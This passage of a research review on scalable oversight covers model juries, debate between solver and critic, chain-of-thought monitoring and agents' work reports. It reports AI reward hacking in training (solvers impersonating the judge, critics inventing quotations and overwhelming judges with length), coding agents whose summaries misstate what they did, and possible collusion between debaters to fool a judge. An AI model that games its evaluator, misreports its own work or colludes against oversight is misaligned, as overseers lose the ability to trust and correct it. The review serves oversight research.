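where s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models all fail on 20% of questions and s is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer 1.25% of the time. If s is 0.9, they do so 13% of the time. The measured rate was zero on the two contests, 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with up to ten options. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on the mixed mathematics problems but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

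The two studies also used different baselines. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, while Liu mainly compared it with repeated attempts by one model and with trained checkers. A panel can beat both of Liu's baselines and still lose to its best member, and Liu acknowledges that voting loses in this way when the members are very unequal. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models of unequal accuracy on questions with four options. The models scored from 57.7% to 90.5%. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

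Even in mathematics, the benefit of mixing models was uneven. Liu compared mixed panels with repeated answers from single models of the same average accuracy. Mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on the 2024 contest, but there was little or no difference on the 2025 contest or the science questions.

In many oversight decisions, a checker can only approve or reject, which makes them more like multiple-choice questions than mathematics problems. Designers might get more from a panel by asking each checker for an answer that can vary more, such as its own solution or the line where it sees a fault. Liu did something similar with code, running programs written by different models on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. When all the outputs matched, 95.2% of the programs passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not.

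### Giving judges a trusted source

If models share a false belief, adding more models with that belief won't expose it, but a reliable document might. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three small models from different families, using true statements supported by Wikipedia with a number or a name changed in each. Without a reference text, all three models accepted 15.9% of the statements with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names, about 3 and 18 times the rates expected if their errors were independent. When the models also received a relevant trusted passage, they never all accepted the same false statement. The test used only alterations that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect.

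This was an easy test, because each passage directly contradicted the altered detail. On 190 false scientific claims, the judges had to compare each claim with the abstract of a published paper. With the abstracts, the number of claims that all three judges accepted fell from ten to zero. Their individual errors were still somewhat correlated, so the abstracts did not make the judges independent. Without abstracts, three larger models also unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims.

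The quality of the source mostly affected how many true claims the small judges accepted. When a basic search program chose the evidence, and often missed the right passage, the judges accepted about 2% of false scientific claims by majority vote, compared with 21% without evidence. But they also accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 60%.

Finding a trusted source for every claim can take a lot of work, so a designer may want to look one up only when the judges disagree. That rule misses every error the judges share. On statements with altered numbers, it let through 20.1% of the false ones. Checking every statement that the majority had accepted let through no false ones and took half as many judgments as checking everything. But it never reconsidered the statements the panel had rejected, which included 42% of the true ones.

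Zhou and Lin suggest first testing the panel on a sample with known answers, and giving it sources only if its members accept the same false claims much more often than chance would predict. They also found that sources made the panel worse at rejecting false statements that contradicted themselves, which a careful reader could reject without a source. The panel accepted 1.3% of these statements without sources and 13.8% when it had a reference for every claim.

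## Training a critic against a solver

Most of the checkers described so far followed a prompt and received no reward for finding faults. In adversarial debate, the critic gains whatever reward the solver loses, so it is rewarded for finding faults in the solver's reasoning. Training may teach the solver to hide its mistakes, but it should also make the critic better at finding them.

### Why an opponent should be able to expose a false claim

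In the prime-counting example, Bob exposed a false total by repeatedly naming the half that contained the error. In principle, a critic can do the same with any long argument for a false conclusion, because at least one of its steps must be wrong. Twenty rounds of halving reduce a million steps to one, which the judge can check without following the rest. A solver with a sound argument can defend whichever half the critic picks. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice at Go, who can't tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score once two experts have finished the game.

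Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a critic could challenge a solver that submits a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The solver traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, saying that the code library it relies on doesn't behave that way. The solver cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

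All this requires a critic that can identify which part is false. The 2018 proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic could always find the false part. Real models may detect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the error in the argument for it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people played the debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

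A simple example uses RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Quick tests can prove that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose a dishonest solver claims that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself. It divides the claim in two: there are no other factors below some number X, and there are none from X upward. The critic can tell that at least one half is false, but it can't tell which without some information about the factors. If it guesses, the solver divides that half again, and the critic faces the same difficulty.

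The judge sees a solver that rates every step as very probably correct and a critic that claims there is a mistake somewhere. The judge would see much the same thing if an honest solver gave a long, correct argument and the critic were dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano also described a general method for a dishonest debater. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then assumes that claim and repeats the process. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, yet none looks suspicious by itself.

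The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics and already had about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims should be only 74% sure that they are all true. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough that random checks would find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

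### Asking the critic for probabilities

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the solver write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. This gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate instead, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The solver states an answer, and the critic estimates the probability that it is true.
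2. The solver divides its claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The critic estimates how likely each of these is to be true.
4. The solver picks one estimate that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the solver earns

reward = weight × direction × (outcome − p),

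where p is the critic's probability for the claim under discussion. The direction is 1 if the solver called p too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it called it about right. In the last round, the outcome is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it depends on whether the critic's estimates for the smaller claims support the larger one. The critic loses whatever the solver gains. If the critic gives a claim a probability of 0.3, the solver calls this too low, and the person finds the claim true, the solver earns 0.7 in the last round, where the weight is 1.

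Suppose a dishonest solver splits the RSA-2048 claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the solver picks a part and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. The critic only needed to give reasonable odds, not find the factors, and the solver has to show which of those odds is wrong.

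Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a critic with not too much more computing power than a dishonest solver can always give estimates that the solver cannot beat on average by more than a small margin. An honest solver can also win, but only if its argument is stable. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is.

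Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. A ten-step proof has a ρ of 10 if an error in any one step ruins it. If the only arguments for a true claim are too delicate, the solver will lose even though both sides know the claim is true. The method therefore rejects some right answers to avoid accepting wrong ones.

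Delicate arguments also make training slower. The number of debates needed before the rewards become informative grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. The bound on how much computation the critic needs also grows very fast with the number of smaller claims per round. With ten claims, the bound includes a factor of about a billion, so the solver can only divide its argument into a few parts at a time.

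The work is entirely theoretical. In July 2026, a revised version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might use a proof checker for mathematical claims, which tend to be delicate, and keep prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

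Even a debate that works in principle would be of little use if the judge had to read all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the necessary reading by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

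Their proof represents a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The solver writes down the output of every gate. The critic then gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads this number and checks the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most

log₂ s + 3

bits, because log₂ s bits are enough to number any gate. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, and for a trillion gates about 43.

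They also proved that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs at least about 20 queries. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves almost no queries.

A query in this proof is a single bit, which is much simpler than judging whether a paragraph is convincing. The solver may also have to write out an enormous computation. The theorem shows that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of flaws the critic can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries.

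### DeepMind's training experiment

In reinforcement learning, a model, here called the solver, tries many responses, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model, the judge, assigns the rewards. If the judge makes systematic errors, the solver can learn to exploit them instead of getting better at the task.

The first experiments in training language models to debate were fairly small. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate training raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points on reading-comprehension questions. Training a single model to persuade the judge, a setup called consultancy, brought no such gain. The debaters argued for assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment did not measure whether debate teaches a model to solve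 problems.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics:

1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes on whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
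4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic with different prompts and was trained on both roles. Neither the judge nor the opponent could see its chain of thought. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that but soon surpassed the judge.

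The team compared debate with training that had no critic, and with training in which a program rewarded the solver for matching the true answer. Otherwise, they used the true answers only to measure progress. On problems kept out of training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with the true answers. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

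Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the gap is only 4.7 points and the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the percentage would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate peaked higher than training with the judge alone at 99.9%, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

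### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Comparing peak accuracy also makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward from the judge kept rising. A developer would need true answers to know when to stop, and a developer who had them would train on them directly. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so a developer who trained for too long would lose much less accuracy.

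To see why accuracy fell, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

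Suppose a solver gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Once the solver has learned to sound more convincing, the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The solver's reward rises from 72% to 96%, although it is no better at mathematics, and the MCC falls to 0.20. These numbers are invented, but the judge's MCC did fall steadily in the runs without a critic, while it stayed stable for much longer in the runs with one.

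In the transcripts, the solver trained without a critic began adding comments that pretended to come from the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the solver did not learn this impersonation, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes blamed the problem.

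These tricks spread easily because one trick can work on every question, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. When trained on a fifth of the data, solvers rewarded for correct answers lost much of their ability to handle new problems, while solvers rewarded by the judge lost less of their ability to win its approval. Training on a few questions where a judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on others.

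The team also tried other remedies. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit it even faster. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning first and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A critic helped this judge, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. A weak judge probably gains more from the debate because it can't solve the problem itself.

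Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so early in training, and once wrote that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer". The rewards soon outweighed the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

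### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn about the same reward, so training does little to steer the solver towards right ones.

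The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. To offset this, the team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. The solver's accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

A length limit restrains good critics too, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and without the full explanation, the judge may accept a wrong solution. The limits did not make the critic honest. It often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also raised trivial objections, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The critic that faced the weakened judge was worse. It invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in capital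 letters.

One of the critic's prompts told it to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. Under this prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just as it did under a prompt that asked only for the strongest case against the solver. Telling a critic to be honest is therefore not enough if the reward favours something else.

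Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" whose job is to make the best case whether or not it is true. Accepting dishonesty makes sense if the aim is a better solver. But a critic trained this way would be a poor adviser for a person who wants to know whether an answer is right, and CriticGPT was meant to help people judge that.

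The team also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned fairly well when it only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic to learn from. A critic that recognises an error may therefore still fail to get the judge to accept it.

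### A similar experiment with a different result

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh and groundless objections, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. In debates with several turns, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

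The solver could still improve because a better solution had a better chance of being accepted, even if the judge would probably reject it. The judge here rejected too many correct answers, whereas in DeepMind's runs without a critic it accepted too many wrong ones. Adding a critic may therefore replace one kind of error with another, and a measure such as MCC can detect both.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why that team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used a stronger model and harder problems, so its model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising.

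Length may be just as important. The critiques in the other experiment could be several hundred words long, and DeepMind's critic overwhelmed the judge until the team imposed a limit. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell from the two experiments which mattered more. Long text can sway solvers as well as judges. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains models for peer exchange, reports one case in which agents moved towards a wrong answer that came with longer reasoning.

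DeepMind's result also has limits that a better judge would not remove. Mathematics has answers that a program can check, but on questions of values or taste, a plausible argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. The method also assumes that the solver and critic both try to win. If they were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton recommend starting debate training before models are likely to do this.

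### When an untrained critic is enough

Training a critic is expensive, and a developer might get much of the benefit by prompting one. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models, in which a stronger model acted as solver and critic and a weaker one as judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy, and how often the judge worked through the evidence itself when it reached a correct verdict:

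| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

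The score, macro-F1, weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. The last two changes are within the noise. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, mostly because consultancy did better.

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, where the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to read.

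A common argument for debate is that models find it easier to check an answer than to produce one. That was true of all five pairs, including the two in which debate failed, so it isn't enough to make debate work. Developers can instead measure how much better the critic is than the judge on a sample with known answers. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account with an added mathematics test, describes the dividing line as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

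The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later exchanges. Stopping after one critique would save computation, though the later exchanges might still help in training.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheap way to predict what training would do. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pairing. They then imitated training by having the solver choose its highest-scoring solution from a random handful, and having the critic choose its most damaging critique in the same way. If the solver chooses the best of n draws from N solutions, the chance that it picks the solution ranked i-th from the bottom is

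(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the top one has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Increasing the number of draws, n, selects more strongly for solutions the judge rates highly, without training the solver.

On programming problems, this pressure made the judge more likely to approve solutions but made the solutions less likely to be correct. Adding a prompted critic stopped the decline. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably change the solver's accuracy on any of the three tasks.

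This seems to conflict with DeepMind's early trials, in which critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. But the two methods test the critic to very different degrees. Choosing among 50 existing solutions gives a solver little chance to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas long training gives it many. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic might start to matter only once the solver has learned to exploit the prompted one. Its main tests also covered just 28 questions. Its debaters could not reason before they wrote, so the critic sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt it.

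## Whether the written reasoning can be relied on

In DeepMind's experiment, the critic and the judge read the solver's solution but not its chain of thought. A checker that also read the chain of thought might catch more errors, because a model may write down doubts and abandoned attempts there that it leaves out of its answer. But the chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the checker may misjudge what it reads.

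Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness and monitorability as separate problems in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular reader, human or machine, can detect it from the chain of thought or the answer more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict. The researchers tested both properties on open models, mainly DeepSeek-14B.

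### A convincing account of a bug that wasn't there

In one test, models had to determine whether a piece of code contained a security flaw, what kind it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. To look for a link between the written reasoning and the model's computation, the researchers found a pattern in DeepSeek-14B's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, then held that pattern at its average level while the model worked. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with random patterns. This is modest evidence that the pattern influenced the answer, but it doesn't prove that the whole chain of thought was faithful.

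A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. Its combined rating matched a human expert's in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Under stricter instructions to quote evidence from the code, it rated almost no analysis correct. A second human expert who saw the same material agreed with the first far more often than the jury did.

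In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program set aside too little memory for a copy, causing an overflow. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen that way. All three jurors accepted the analysis. They already had the information needed to reject it, so more detailed reasoning from the model would not necessarily have helped.

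Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 to be better monitors. But once monitors might be better than human experts, researchers can no longer use agreement with human ratings to show that the monitors are right. They would need other evidence, such as the result of running an exploit that a model claims to have found.

### A hint that was easy to detect but hard to explain

A monitor can also succeed without showing that the chain of thought is faithful. The researchers took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a statement that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. DeepSeek-14B chose that option on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. For example, it correctly linked a medieval pope's remarks about Jerusalem to pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" favoured that answer.

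OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly separated the answers swayed by a hint from the others in all 22 cases it was given. It would have done just as well by checking only whether the final answer matched the hint, so the test does not show that reading the chain of thought helped.

About 73% of the chains of thought in this test mentioned the expert. That doesn't establish how the hint changed the answer, so the researchers looked for the part of the model that carried its influence. They copied internal activity from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right option came back:

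restored share = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right option to the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, half of the preference has returned. None of seven tests found a part that restored the preference more in swayed cases than in the others. The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

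Li and colleagues propose that researchers report which of three links they have tested and which they have assumed. These links run from the model to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. On this evidence, a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but could not present the chain of thought to students as a record of how the model reached its answer.

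### Right answers with wrong steps

A critic can check whether the steps in a chain of thought prove the answer, even if nobody knows whether the chain is faithful. Ordinary prose is hard to check mechanically, so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems generated by a program that records which quantities each solution needs.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. To keep numbers small, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

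A program checked four things in each solution:

1. The solution defines every quantity before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The last step defines the quantity in the question.

Suppose a solution should add the number of salivary glands to the 18 ilea, but adds the number of manatees in the marsh instead. Both numbers are 21, so the answer is still right, but the step is wrong and fails the second check.

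The team trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid solutions. It then tested them on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with invalid steps | Invalid solutions with a fault visible in the steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
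| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 21.9% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 48.8% |

As the last column shows, a critic that reads only the steps could find fewer than half of the invalid solutions that led to right answers on the hardest problems. Nearly all the others used a wrong quantity in some step, which the critic could detect only by comparing the solution with the problem. The program classed none of the faults as arithmetic errors, so rechecking the arithmetic would have helped little.

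A critic that also had the problem could find the remaining invalid steps, but if it rejected every answer with an invalid step, it would throw out 750 of the 2,376 right answers on the hardest problems. On the problems with 15 operations, the same rule would reject only 20 of 4,047 right answers. Testing a critic on familiar problems could therefore make it look much more reliable than it would be on harder ones.

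### Steps that help without making sense

The same study tested whether the steps had to be readable to be useful. In some training examples, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the text of the first tenth of the sentences in each solution. The resulting model wrote scrambled text too, and none of its solutions passed the checks. It still got 60% of the hardest problems right, about the same as the model trained on intact solutions.

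A model whose written reasoning had 30% of its sentences scrambled solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, while a model trained to give only the answer solved 25%. The partly unreadable text still helped the first model reach the answer.

Another model learned from solutions to unrelated problems. It wrote irrelevant steps every time, yet solved 82% of problems within the range of its training. A model that wrote no steps solved 88%, so the irrelevant steps didn't help the model and would only have misled a reader.

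A solution that computes only what the question needs can also mislead, because the model seems to have planned ahead. To test this, the researchers kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. The share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of those steps led towards the quantity in the original question, so the models had partly learned what such problems usually ask for.

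These models were tiny and trained on one artificial task, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems. The checks also measure whether the written steps are valid, not whether they are faithful to how the model computed its answer. A model might compute an answer correctly but describe the computation wrongly.

### Who can read the reasoning

Outside checkers can't see the full chain of thought of most leading commercial models. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, and recent Claude models return no reasoning text without such a request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which compared what several companies provide, reported that Anthropic returns the raw text to customers who ask for it. That description fits an older model. AWS's *Differences in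 thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return summaries.

Other developers have similar restrictions. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Google both offered summaries of a model's reasoning on request but not the raw text, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series. Both companies can also return an encrypted copy, which lets the model pick up its reasoning later in a conversation. xAI's *Model Capabilities* describes encrypted reasoning for Grok 4.7.

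DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought with the answer. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss can also read its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this, according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Li and colleagues point out that a summary of the reasoning may leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A critic that reads only the summary would then miss the passages most likely to reveal a weak step.

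Designers who want independent checkers can use models from several companies, which can make errors somewhat less correlated. But a critic from one company gets only the visible responses of another company's closed model, and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. A team that wants full reasoning from more than one developer has to choose models that expose it, such as DeepSeek's or gpt-oss.

### Reasoning that models can read and people can't

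Encrypted reasoning doesn't solve the problem, even within one company. Anthropic allows some Claude models to read reasoning produced by others. Claude Fable 5.2 can read Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning and so can't be used to critique it.

On recent Claude models, the encrypted reasoning fails a check if a developer changes the instructions or an earlier message. That makes it hard to pass the reasoning to a critic with different instructions. A model may also refuse to repeat its internal reasoning in the visible response.

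When a conversation moves between compatible Claude models, the second model can use reasoning that the people running the system can't read, though Anthropic can decrypt it. The design mentioned earlier, in which agents exchange lists of numbers instead of words, is even harder to oversee because there is no text to recover.

### The agent's own report

In everyday work, people often rely on an even shorter account, the message a coding agent writes after finishing a job to describe what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with automatic logs of 355,942 actions from 5,851 real sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 670 sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and it was typically about 40 characters long.

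They measured what the reports left out as

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to / all logged actions).

The reports referred to about one action in eleven, an omission of about 0.91. At that rate, an agent that took 55 actions would refer to about 5 of them. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to recover just the types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

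A good summary should leave out most routine steps, so these figures don't show that agents were hiding anything. But the reports were no more complete in sessions that went well than in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader could not treat an incomplete report as a warning sign. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had actually done, so a supervisor is most likely to be misled when the job has not gone as expected.

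Asking another model to compare the report with the log may not be enough to catch unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked one such model on 99 claims, chosen to include every kind of verdict. A person reading the same logs found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. The researchers therefore did not use the model's verdicts to judge how often agents made false claims.

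### Marking the important moments

A monitor could avoid interpreting a long chain of thought by looking for markers that the model has learned to insert. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (*Behavior Cue Reasoning*, 2026) trained two open models to write a marker and their current best answer whenever that answer changed. Other markers signalled that the model would continue or stop.

To make the training examples, the researchers cut off existing chains of thought after each step and had the model answer immediately. They then inserted each new answer at the point where it first appeared. The training did not reduce performance, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics contest problems rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

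A second model learned when to end the reasoning. In mathematics, it could do this using only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, and it saved up to half of the wasted tokens. When the researchers forced Qwen to continue past the point where it would have stopped, it never changed its answer, though the extra text may look like checking.

The safety test was a game in which an agent had to reach objects without breaking rules about hazards, such as staying away from lava. A rule-based monitor checked each proposed move. If the model chose an unsafe one, the monitor replaced it with the last safe move the model had proposed, or with no move. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%. More than 80% of the chains of thought that ended in an unsafe move contained a safe one earlier.

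The markers alone did not improve safety, since the model with markers but no monitor also succeeded 46% of the time. The result depended on rules that could identify unsafe moves almost perfectly, which is much easier in a small game than in real work. When the researchers trained language models as safety monitors instead, even the best was too unreliable to use. Cui and colleagues also warn that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

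### One monitor for many kinds of behaviour

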